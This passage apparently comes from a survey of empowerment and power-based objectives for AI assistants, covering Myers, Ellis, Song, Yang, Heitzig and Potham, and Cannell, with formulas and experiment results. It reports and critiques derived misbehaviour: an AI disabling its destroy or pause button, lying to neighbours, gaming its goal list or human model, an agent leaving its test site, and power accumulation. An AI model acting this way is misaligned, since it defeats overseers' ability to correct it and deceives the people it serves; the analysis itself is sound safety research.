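A drawback of using people's real behaviour is that unused options don't affect the score. If someone always goes to the same room, the robot could lock the other three without lowering its score. Nussbaum's example of women who stay at home because they may face violence outside is more serious. An assistant scored on such a woman's effective empowerment could likewise cancel the buses she has never dared to take. In Sen's terms, the measure is closer to functioning than to capability, and it brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. However, the score does fall if an electrode makes someone content to lie still in front of open doors.

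An assistant could also raise the score by changing how people behave. Suppose someone picks a favourite room 70% of the time and each of three other rooms 10%. Their choice carries about 1.36 bits. If the assistant wore down their preference until they chose at random, the choice would carry 2 bits, even though they had gained no new options and had lost something they liked.

The score also doesn't depend on whether people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with two goals, in which a person gets what they want 90% of the time. If someone rewires the controls so that those for each goal produce the other outcome, the person's actions still carry 0.9 bits of information about what will happen, but the person never gets what they want. If the wiring stayed the same, a real person would soon learn to use each goal's controls to get the other. The example is more worrying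 for systems too complicated for people to work out.

### Learning to tell real futures from decoys

In complicated settings nobody can calculate these probabilities directly. AvE got around this by simulating random actions, but Myers and colleagues train neural networks on records of what happened. The technique is known as contrastive learning, and it works as follows:

1. The person and the assistant act together while a program records each state, both of their actions, and a state from some time later.
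2. One network sees the current state and both actions, and learns to pick out the real later state from a batch of decoys taken from other moments.
3. A second network learns to do the same without seeing the person's action.
4. The program subtracts the second network's score for the real later state from the first network's score. The difference estimates how much the person's action helped to predict that state.
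5. The assistant receives the difference as a reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Then the cycle starts again.

For example, a cook picks up an onion, and some time later a pot is full. If the networks' scores imply that the full pot had a 40% chance given the cook's action and a 10% chance without that information, the assistant's reward is log₂(0.4 / 0.1) = 2 bits. If the pot was going to fill up anyway, the reward is close to zero. The assistant also has to plan, because some actions help only later. In a test with movable blocks, a version that always took the most empowering action at that moment did far worse.

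### When more influence means more reward

Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment can guarantee people a minimum level of success:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

J is the person's average reward across all the things they might want, on a scale from 0 to 1. β measures how consistently they choose better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. If β equals e, an effective empowerment of 0.09 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.3, and 0.36 guarantees at least 0.6.

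The proof is about the distant future, on which a single action has almost no direct effect. An action still helps predict where the person will end up, because it is a clue to what they want. But actions are good clues only if some get people noticeably more of what they want than others do. So if people's actions help a lot in predicting the distant future, those people must be able to get at least some of what they want.

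The result needs two strong assumptions, besides a standard model of how people choose. The first is that people are equally likely to want anything, so that, averaged over everything a person might want, the position of a useless switch matters as much as which room they are in. Myers and colleagues say the argument would need a correction term for more realistic wants. The second is that people can eventually reach every possible state, which is false wherever something can't be undone, such as a death or a fire that destroys a family's house and everything in it.

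Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only a minimum average reward. An assistant might raise that minimum by increasing effective empowerment from 0.09 to 0.36, yet leave the person worse off because their actual average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

### A simulated kitchen, and a family with a child

Myers and colleagues tested their method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained by imitation played the human cook, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes. They compared their assistant with one that inferred what the cook wanted, one that acted at random, and AvE. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

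| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

The new method did best in all three settings, but reward inference was a weak baseline. It did much worse than random behaviour in Cramped Room and about as well as random behaviour in the other two, so these results tell us little about how a good version of it would have done. The new method also scored 21% to 40% more than a random assistant, which is better evidence that it works.

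In one game in Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that it did this because it gave the cook's action more effect. Filling the second pot might have produced soup sooner. An assistant scored on influence is rewarded for making your choice matter, even when a different choice would have served you better.

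No real people took part. Myers and colleagues note that real people may behave differently from the simulated cook, and that the assistant needs to see everything the person does. They also warn that an assistant able to limit what it observes might do so to get a higher reward.

They think the main risk is that a person's goal may limit what else they can do. Their example is a family that has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday after having a child. Nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

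Suppose a couple picks a holiday at random from 16 destinations each year, and from only 4 once they have a child. Their choice then carries 2 bits of information instead of 4. But parents also have an enormous influence on their child's life, so an assistant that counted this might favour parenthood, and might even press it on couples who didn't want it. Whether the assistant favours parenthood should depend on whether the couple wants a child, but it would instead depend on which parts of life the designer included and how far ahead the assistant looked.

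### A coding assistant that stops before the decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to large language models (LLMs) that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block of code, which the programmer accepts and then has to repair where it rested on a wrong guess. The paper's training method, Empower, aims to produce an assistant that writes the obvious part and leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

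The method starts with finished programs. It cuts each one off at a random point, and a language model estimates how predictable the text after the cut is. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation that satisfies this rule:

−log₂ p(continuation) < η

Here p is the probability that the language model gives to the whole continuation, and η is a threshold in bits. With a threshold of 4, the continuation must have a probability above 1 in 16. Suppose the programmer has typed "for i in range(" and the finished program continues as in this invented example:

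| Next piece of text | Its probability | Probability of everything so far | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| len( | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| prices | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| )): | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| total | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.87 |
| += | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2.02 |
| max | 0.05 | 0.01 | 6.34 |

The assistant learns to stop after writing "+=", so the programmer decides what to add to the total. With a threshold of 0.32 bits, it would learn to write only "len(". Training doesn't require user ratings or information about what the programmer is trying to do.

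In a double-blind study, eighteen people each worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, using a threshold of 4 bits. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the Empower assistant. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. More people (61%) found its suggestions relevant, but with so few participants that could easily be chance.

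These figures also imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the Empower assistant and 21 from the other, and rejected more than nine in ten from both. The study therefore shows that people preferred fewer interruptions and shorter, better suggestions, but not that they had more influence over anything. Sharma and colleagues found that users may approve of disempowering conversations. They recommend interviews and records of many sessions to find out how people's sense of empowerment changes, which fifteen minutes with each assistant was too short to show.

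Ellis and colleagues measured success on 554 problems, using another language model to simulate the programmer. This model accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added its own code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Trained to write the next 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
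| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

The paper's summary reports an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline. Only the first row shows a gain of about that size over the 20-token assistant, and the other five gains range from 31% to 151%. That assistant is also a weak baseline, since it did worse than the untrained assistant with the Llama programmer. Still, Empower came first in every row, and its lead over the untrained assistant was large in most of them. None of the comparisons had the simulated programmer working alone, so the results don't show how much any of these assistants helped.

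### Whether an unpredictable word is a decision

Ellis and colleagues connect their rule to effective empowerment through a simple identity:

I(next word; future) = H(next word) − H(next word | future)

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first H is how unsure you are about what the programmer will write next, and the second is how unsure you would still be after seeing what came later. The second can't be negative, so the programmer's influence through their next word is at most the uncertainty about that word. If the word is perfectly predictable, writing it gives them no influence by this measure, so the assistant can write it for them without reducing their influence.

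The reverse doesn't follow, because an unpredictable word may hardly matter. A programmer might call a variable "total" or "sum" with equal probability. The choice carries 1 bit and changes the text of many later lines, but the program does the same thing either way.

Predictable words can matter a lot. If 95% of programmers let a program overwrite old files without asking, an assistant trained this way may fill in that setting for everyone, including the 5% who would have chosen differently. Those programmers can reject the suggestion only if they notice it. Important decisions often have a usual answer, so this weakness would be more serious in an assistant that handled contracts or medical forms.

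The rule also adds up uncertainty over the whole suggestion. After about 38 words that are each 93% predictable, the total reaches 4 bits and the assistant stops, even if there is no decision near that point. The rule also uses the language model's uncertainty, which may be high even when the programmer knows exactly what comes next, because the model has no access to the problem the programmer is solving.

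Empower directly measures predictability, which is a reasonable guide to when a coding assistant should stop and is much easier to calculate than influence. But the training doesn't check what happens to the programmer's choices afterwards. Ellis and colleagues tested Empower only on competitive programming problems and say that ordinary software may need a better way of estimating what is predictable.

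### High scores from error messages

The same measure can be applied to AI systems themselves. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses effective empowerment to judge how capable these agents are without scoring them on any task. It adapts the contrastive method to text, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as the same state.

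In two simple games, their estimates closely followed values they could calculate exactly. They then tested four older models, including GPT-4o, on realistic websites. In three of the four kinds of site, models with more effective empowerment also tended to do better at their tasks. The exception was online shopping, where the models could navigate the sites but may have struggled to reason about prices.

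Some high scores did not reflect ability. On a test built around a copy of Reddit, one model left the copy for real websites in 40% of its attempts. It reached many different pages and failed its tasks, but its empowerment score was about as high as those of better models. In a customer service test, small models invented many invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. Much of what happened next could be predicted from their actions, so they scored above a larger model.

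These are real cases of the problem with the useless switches, which could also arise with people. An assistant could raise a person's effective empowerment by surrounding them with things that respond to every touch, as long as the person kept touching them. Song and colleagues give the example of a salary negotiation, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

The measure may be more useful for noticing when an AI gains power. Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a website and gave no reward for finding them. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The measure averaged 0.27 bits for typing correct login details and slightly below zero for typing wrong ones. The true value can't be negative, so the negative average is an estimation error. A monitor based on this measure might flag an agent that gets access to something important, even if nobody had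 listed it in advance.

### What happens to everyone else

Suppose a manager's AI assistant keeps booking the best meeting rooms. The manager has more freedom, and the rest of the team has less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues call this bystander disempowerment, and define it by comparing two assistants:

D = (bystander's effective empowerment with a reference assistant) − (bystander's effective empowerment with the trained assistant)

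Both quantities are sums of the bystander's influence over a whole period. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. The reference in the experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

They also prove a theorem about actions that help the user and harm the bystander. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the reference assistant would, and each costs the bystander at least 0.2 bits. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits, and is worse off overall unless the assistant's other behaviour makes up the loss. The theorem does little more than add up these losses, and it doesn't establish how often assistants behave this way.

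Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds in which a user and a bystander walk towards their own goals on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes. Each gets a new goal after reaching the old one. The assistant can move boxes. One kind of assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and another worked out the user's goal and helped them reach it. Neither assistant's reward depended on the bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and counted how many led to disempowerment.

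| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rate ranged from 27% to 96%, and more powerful assistants weren't always worse. When the assistant could only move boxes next to itself, its objective made no significant difference. When it could move any box, the assistant that maximised empowerment did much less harm than the one that inferred goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that it could help the user in more ways and so was less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident.

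The gap widened when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them. If that is right, its lower rate comes from that assumption and not from any concern for bystanders.

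The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never let them out because this wouldn't have helped the user.

Whether the trapped bystander was disempowered depends on what the trained assistant is compared with. It left the bystander worse off than an assistant acting at random would have, because random actions would sometimes have moved the box. But it left them no worse off than they would have been with no assistant at all. If failing to rescue someone counts as disempowering them, the percentages include some cases that many people would call neglect.

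Yang and colleagues also estimate empowerment in a way that differs from their definition. Their program gives every possible first move equal weight, has everyone move at random for two more steps, and records where the person ends up. This measures how restricted people's movements are over three steps and ignores how they actually behave. The results are therefore less informative about effective empowerment, although the method does count options that people don't use.

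### Whose influence should count

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in another 110 layouts. The assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. In those layouts, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders did better at reaching their goals with the new assistant, but users did worse.

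Adding up everyone's bits with equal weight has the same fault that Sen found in maximising total satisfaction. If an hour of the assistant's time would give a healthy person 3 bits and a disabled person 2, the assistant would always help the healthy person. Unequal weights could correct this, but someone has to choose them, and Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer. The assistant would also need to know what each bystander is able to do, which is hard in a building full of strangers. Heitzig and Potham's own measure includes a rule for combining people's power.

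Counting only the user's empowerment is also a choice about fairness, and it favours whoever can afford the best assistant. Myers and colleagues warn designers to be careful about whom they empower, because power has been shared unequally in the past. They add that changing one sign in the formula would produce an assistant that minimises a person's empowerment, which someone could use to handicap political opponents.

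## Heitzig and Potham's measure of the goals a person could attain

Channel capacity includes influence that nobody wants, and effective empowerment leaves out options that people don't use. In their August 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham try to avoid both problems by measuring how likely a person would be to reach a goal if they pursued it. The AI estimates the person's chances of reaching each goal on a list of goals that people might have, so it doesn't need to know which one the person actually has. It then combines the results into a score for that person and then for everybody.

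### The chance of reaching one goal

A goal here is a set of states of the world. "Having bread in the house" covers every state with bread in the house, whatever the weather. The goal-attainment capability C for a goal g is

- 1 if the present state already satisfies g;
- 0 if everything has ended without g;
- otherwise γ × the average of C over the possible next states.

γ is slightly below 1, so success counts for less the longer it takes. If γ is 0.99, a person with an 80% chance of getting bread from a shop three steps away has a capability of 0.99³ × 0.8, or about 0.78.

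The average is calculated as if the person were trying to reach g, even if they never would. An AI scored on effective empowerment could, without lowering its score, cancel a bus that a woman is too frightened to catch. An AI using this measure has to estimate what would happen if she tried to get to town. If she would probably turn back in fear, her capability is low, and the AI could raise it by making the bus stop safe.

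Heitzig and Potham start from axioms here too. The capability should depend only on the probability of each course of events, be zero only when the goal cannot be attained, and rise whenever the prospects at the next step improve. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

### From many goals to a number of bits

A person's individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

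The sum covers every goal on the list. The reliability parameter ζ must be above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which means squaring each capability before adding it to the sum.

| What the person can attain | Sum of squares | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Two goals for certain | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| One goal for certain, two with a 50% chance each | 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5 | 0.58 bits |
| Four goals with a 50% chance each | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 bits |

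Without the squaring, all three people would have 1 bit. Seven axioms lead to this formula:

1. Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to.
2. Raising any capability raises power, without sudden jumps.
3. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them ranks higher.
4. Adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing.
5. Moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power.
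6. Shrinking all capabilities by the same factor, as a delay would, doesn't change how situations rank.
7. Power adds up across unrelated parts of life.

Axioms 1 to 4 require transforming the capability for each goal in the same way, then adding up the results. Axiom 5 means the transformation must curve upwards, so that raising a capability from 80% to 90% adds more than raising it from 10% to 20%. Axiom 6 then allows only powers, such as the square. Axiom 7 introduces the logarithm, so that the bits from separate choices add up. A choice of four meals (2 bits) and a separate choice of two films (1 bit) make eight combinations, or 3 bits.

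Axioms 1 and 5 are troubling together. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of recovering if they try to, and a 60% chance of seeing a film they might want to see. If an AI shifts ten percentage points from recovery to the film, the sum of squares rises from 0.45 to 0.53. Power goes up because the film was already more likely, and the formula doesn't account for recovery mattering more.

If every goal is either certain or impossible, individual power is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals, so it ranks situations the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. Terrible outcomes count too, because Heitzig and Potham require every possible state to belong to at least one goal. A designer could reduce how much they count by putting all the terrible states into one broad goal, but would then have to decide which states are terrible.

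The measure does give the sealed pod a low score. If the pod satisfies only one goal on the list and the woman can't attain any other, she has 0 bits, however blissful she is. A person outside who could reliably attain 1,000 goals has about 10 bits. The AI couldn't raise the woman's score by persuading her to want only bliss, because the list doesn't depend on what she currently wants.

### Protecting whoever has least

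To combine people's scores, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where the sum covers everyone and ξ sets how much inequality matters. This is simpler than it looks when ξ is 1. If a person can reliably attain n goals, their term in the sum is 1/n, and the AI tries to make the total of these fractions small.

Suppose Anna and Ben can each attain two goals, so the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI takes away one of Anna's goals, her fraction becomes 1. The total then stays above 1 even if Ben gets a million goals, so no benefit to Ben can make up for Anna losing her last choice. In general, Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 other people who also start with two goals can't make up for such a loss.

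That protection is strong when only two people are involved, but it weakens as more are added. If ξ is 1 and Carla joins Anna and Ben, also with two goals, the total is 1.5. If Anna then drops to one goal while Ben and Carla go up to five each, the total falls to 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, so the AI would take away Anna's last choice. Protecting her against gains to eight billion people would need a ξ of about 33, and the AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except the worst off.

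The rule still does much better than adding up everyone's bits, which would favour giving a healthy person 3 more bits over giving a disabled person 2 more. If the healthy person starts with 6 bits, the disabled person starts with 3, and ξ is 1, helping the healthy person lowers the rule's total by about 0.014 and helping the disabled person lowers it by about 0.094, so the AI would help the disabled person.

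The formula adds a positive fraction to the total for each person, so every extra person makes the score worse, and the least powerful people worsen it most. An AI that could influence births, or who counts as a person, would therefore have a reason to keep the number of people counted low. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with identifying who counts as human, and compare them to similar problems in welfare economics.

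### Steady power, safe bets and a little randomness

The AI also has to weigh people's power now against their power later. The axioms for this allow three kinds of formula, and Heitzig and Potham choose the one that ranks steady power above fluctuating power with the same average. With the relevant parameters at 1 and ignoring discounting, two periods at 2 bits each score higher than a period at 1 bit followed by a period at 3 bits. They make a similar choice about risk, so an even chance of 1 bit or 3 bits is worth about 1.68 bits, which is less than the average of 2.

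Finally, the AI maximises the result only softly. It takes each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × score), where the score is the long-term power the action leads to, in bits. If β is 1, it is twice as likely to pick an action that scores one bit higher than another. The maximisation is soft because the measure will almost certainly miss something important about power, and an AI that always took the top-scoring action would be more likely to exploit that omission.

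Softness helps with small errors but hardly at all with large ones. If a mistake in the AI's model makes a harmful action look 10 bits better than a safe one, the AI takes the harmful action about 1,000 times as often.

### Menus and confirmations

Heitzig and Potham worked out what an AI with this objective would do in several simple situations. In one, it decides how many options to offer someone who makes mistakes. The person picks the option they want with probability

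e^b / (e^b + k − 1)

where k is the number of options and b measures how rational the person is. The best number of options is roughly (e^b − 1) / (ζ − 1), which comes to 19 when b is 3 and ζ is 2.

| Options offered | Chance of picking the one they want | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

An AI maximising channel capacity would offer as many options as it could, so any limit is an improvement. But with the highest-scoring menu, which has 19 options, the person gets what they want barely more than half the time. Many people would prefer the menu of five. Being better at choosing doesn't help, because the AI would then offer more options. With b at 5, it would offer about 147, and the success rate would again be about half. A designer could shorten the menus by raising ζ to 10, for example, which would cut the 19 options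 to two.

People also give orders by mistake. In another example, a person wants the AI to do A or B and has a 10% chance of an error each time they speak. The AI can commit in advance to acting only after it has heard the same order a certain number of times in a row. If an answer doesn't match, they start again. With γ at 0.99, the capabilities work out as follows:

| Times the person must give the order | Capability |
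|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |

So the AI asks for confirmation once. Asking again would catch a few more mistakes, but it would take longer and give the person more chances to slip up while confirming a correct order. Delay also helps when an action is irreversible, since the person can change their mind until the AI acts. The AI eventually obeys, because the person couldn't attain the goal if it never carried out their orders.

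### Labelled buttons and the off switch

People can plan better if they know how the AI will respond, so this objective also rewards the AI for making binding commitments. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI with a few buttons, each of which it can label with something it promises to do. It would choose promises that together serve as many of the person's possible goals as well as possible, and the person would press whichever button suited them. This gives the AI a reason to make its responses useful, whereas Salge and Polani's robot had a reason to respond consistently to people but not to do anything they wanted.

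The most worrying derived behaviour concerns the AI's own survival. Heitzig and Potham imagine an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button gives the person another choice, worth 1 bit, but the AI can't help while it is paused or ever again once it is destroyed. It usually disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to pause it too often or considers its help too valuable.

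In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI keeps the pause button working if it expects to be paused less than about one eleventh of the time. However, that calculation raises the number of bits to a power, whereas the objective itself puts the number of bits in the exponent. Using the objective as defined, with ξ and the parameter for steadiness both at 1, the condition becomes

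γ × p < 1 / (2^d − 1)

where p is the share of time the AI expects to be paused and d is the number of bits its help is worth. For 10 bits the limit is about 1 in 1,000, and for 20 bits it is about 1 in a million.

The higher an AI's estimate of its own usefulness, the more likely it is to disable its pause button. It is also most likely to do so when people most want to press the button. An AI that overestimates its usefulness might be the kind that people need to pause, so a designer would be unwise to let the objective determine whether the AI keeps the button.

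### Side effects that Heitzig and Potham concede

Heitzig and Potham expect that the AI would sometimes deceive people about one another. Suppose two neighbours would each help repair a shared well only if they thought the other would. The AI could falsely tell each that the other had promised to help. Both would then repair the well, and everyone's power would rise. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI itself predicts. This penalty would also give the AI a reason to share its predictions.

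The AI might also gain more power than it gives. For example, if it does scientific research and tells people everything it finds, it may be the only one that can understand some of the findings. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem as long as human power rises too. But the score counts only the power people have if the AI behaves as expected. If it doesn't, a wider gap between its power and theirs leaves them in a weaker position.

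As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose making the AI plan as though, at any step, it might break down or start trying to minimise human power. It would then have a reason to keep people able to manage without it, and less reason to gather power that a corrupted version could use against them. The designer would have to choose how likely the AI should assume these failures are.

The measure could also be used as a limit instead of a goal. An AI could help its user with whatever they ask, as long as it doesn't expect everyone's long-term power to fall below the present level. This would remove the incentive to keep accumulating options, though an AI could still game its estimate of the limit.

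### One test, with a key and a door

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the objective on a robot in a small simulated grid. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned by trial and error to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

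Stepping aside is a good sign, because the robot wasn't instructed to do so and would otherwise have blocked the person's path. But Du and colleagues' empowerment assistant had already freed simulated people trapped behind blocks, so the test doesn't show that the new measure works better than the old one. The grid held only one person, so the test couldn't show whether the measure protects the least powerful. It also included no situation in which the robot could gain by deceiving someone or disabling an off switch. Heitzig and Potham plan a follow-up paper on larger settings and call for tests with real people.

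### Attainment, revelation, influence and capacity

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, proved how this measure relates to the ones based on information. They add a quantity called goal revelation, which is how many bits you learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If four people want four different rooms and each walks into the right one, you learn 2 bits about each person's goal. For a given situation,

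floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence exercised ≤ channel capacity

Each step has a simple reason behind it:

- If people usually attain their goals, you can usually guess someone's goal from what they end up with. A success rate therefore guarantees a minimum amount of revelation, and this minimum rises with individual power. The proof assumes that all goals are equally likely and that no outcome satisfies two of them.
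- A goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so what happens can't reveal more about the goal than the person's actions contribute.
- Channel capacity is the most influence that any behaviour could exercise, so nobody's real behaviour can exceed it.

None of this holds in reverse. The table compares working controls with the earlier examples of the swapped controls and the board of switches. The working controls serve two goals, fail 10% of the time and are the only ones the person has.

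| Situation | Floor from attainment | Revelation | Influence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working controls | 0.53 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Swapped controls | 0 | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Useless switches, rooms blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 bits |

When the controls are swapped, you can still tell what the person wanted, because it is whatever they didn't get. They never attain a goal, but of the four measures, only the floor from attainment changes. An AI trained to maximise any of the other three would have no reason to swap the controls back.

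The order held in all the random situations that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated, but the measures often ranked different situations first. The situation with the most attainment also had the most revelation in 41.8% of the groups of 50, and the one with the most revelation also had the most capacity in 57.8%. The differences were usually small, since the situation with the most attainment ranked on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. The measures agreed less as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

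They also propose a way to monitor an AI that people are already using. You record how often users get what they were after, and how many of the listed goals a typical outcome satisfies whether or not anyone wanted them. Suppose there are ten goals, users succeed 80% of the time, and an average outcome satisfies two of the ten. Chance alone would give a 20% success rate. The difference guarantees at least 1.2 bits of revelation:

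0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.8) = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2

If users succeeded only 20% of the time, the guarantee would be zero. A falling figure could be an early sign that people are losing control. Someone also has to check the success rate, because a system that never gave people what they wanted would still score above zero. They also have to find out what users wanted, which Sharma and colleagues found hard to tell from transcripts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training an AI on this figure because the AI would learn to distort it.

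### Padding the list of goals

The measure depends on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive this list from what language models have learned about people in general, which would avoid collecting data on individuals. They accept that the list can be wrong or open to manipulation, because it may divide some goals much more finely than others. If it has one entry for recovering from an illness and 100 for different colours of wallpaper, an AI can raise the measure more by supplying wallpaper than by finding a cure.

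Goals that are always true do more damage. Suppose someone pads the list with 1,000 entries such as "the sun exists". Anna and Ben can each attain two real goals, but now each appears able to attain 1,002. If the AI takes one of Anna's real goals and gives Ben two more, the total of their fractions falls, so the AI would make the trade. Without the padding, nothing given to Ben could have justified taking that goal from Anna. The measure therefore protects the least powerful only if the list doesn't overstate how many goals they can attain.

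One alternative Heitzig and Potham offer is to count every possible state as a goal instead of keeping a separate list. Nobody could then pad the list directly. But every arrangement of the useless switches would become a goal, and these arrangements far outnumber the rooms, so the AI would block the rooms again. In their 2025 paper, they had thought single states were too specific to serve as goals in complicated settings.

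They also suggest that the AI could learn which goals people actually have and give those more weight, so the wallpaper would count for little. But this would allow two problems that the fixed list was meant to prevent: the AI could raise its score by changing what people want, and someone who had given up hope of a goal would lose the AI's help with it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues confirm that an AI maximising attainment can game how its own goal list is chosen. They announce a separate manuscript on this problem and a design change to fix it, but their published paper gives no details. They do not claim that individual power, revelation or capacity is a safe objective by itself.

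### Flattering models of people and the world

An AI can't observe what people would do with goals they don't have, so it relies on a model of human behaviour. If the model overstates how capable people are, the AI overestimates their power. For example, if the AI believes that the person whose rationality is 3 has a rationality of 5, it offers 147 options and calculates that they have about 5.2 bits of power. In fact they find the option they want 12% of the time and have about 1.1 bits, less than half of what the menu of 19 would have given them.

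A developer might make this mistake honestly, but training could also produce it. If the AI has any influence over how its model of people develops, versions that overrate people will bring higher scores. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking", and say it can also affect the model of the world, including its level of detail. A model might leave out a drug's side effects, or count a legal right to vote as a vote that someone could really cast. Heitzig and Potham want independent researchers to attack the whole design, including these models.

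In an example from Heitzig and Potham, how rationally people act depends on their situation, so an AI could raise their power by helping them think clearly, for instance by letting them rest before a hard decision. This is an attractive use of the human model, and an honest one as long as someone other than the AI keeps the model accurate, because the AI would then gain nothing by just assuming that people had rested.

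Accuracy is harder to judge when predictions affect what they predict. If an AI tells a student that people like her rarely pass an exam, she may not take it, and the records will then support the prediction. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the model predict what would happen if nobody acted on its answer. That would help in this case, but the AI would still have to estimate the student's chances in an exam she has never taken.

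## Cannell's proposal that a superintelligence maximise human empowerment

Heitzig and Potham's AI needs a list of the goals people might have. Four years earlier, Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argued that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could do without one. In this post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell proposed that such an AI should maximise people's empowerment. His argument has four steps:

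1. Agents with very different long-term goals need much the same things first, such as knowledge, wealth, health and influence. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
2. So if someone cares enough about the distant future, the plan that best serves their values is nearly the same as the plan that gives them the most power, whatever those values are.
3. So an AI that maximised people's power would serve their long-term values without having to learn what they are.
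4. Strange futures such as mass wireheading would mostly not happen, because blissful, passive people have very little power.

Cannell's AI would share nearly all of its design with a selfish one. Both would predict how events might unfold, find particular agents in those predictions, and estimate how much power those agents have, except that the selfish AI would look for itself rather than for people. Cannell infers that any technical flaw that stopped Cannell's AI from working would also stop the selfish one. That may be right about feasibility, but it has no bearing on whether people would like the results.

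He also accepts that, because of step 1, an AI working for people would begin by gathering power for itself, just as a selfish AI would, so nobody could tell the two apart by what they said or did. He suggests testing them in simulated worlds and inspecting their internal workings.

### Why patience matters

Step 2 depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.5 per year, a benefit ten years away counts for about a thousandth of the same benefit today. If γ is 0.99, it counts for about 90%. An impatient person spends money now, while a patient one has more reason to invest it. Cannell claims that as γ approaches 1,

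best plan for Σ γᵗ × P ≈ best plan for Σ γᵗ × V

where V is how good the world is at time t by the person's own values, and P is how much power the person has then. He appeals to existing theorems for this, and agreed in the comments that it fails for some values.

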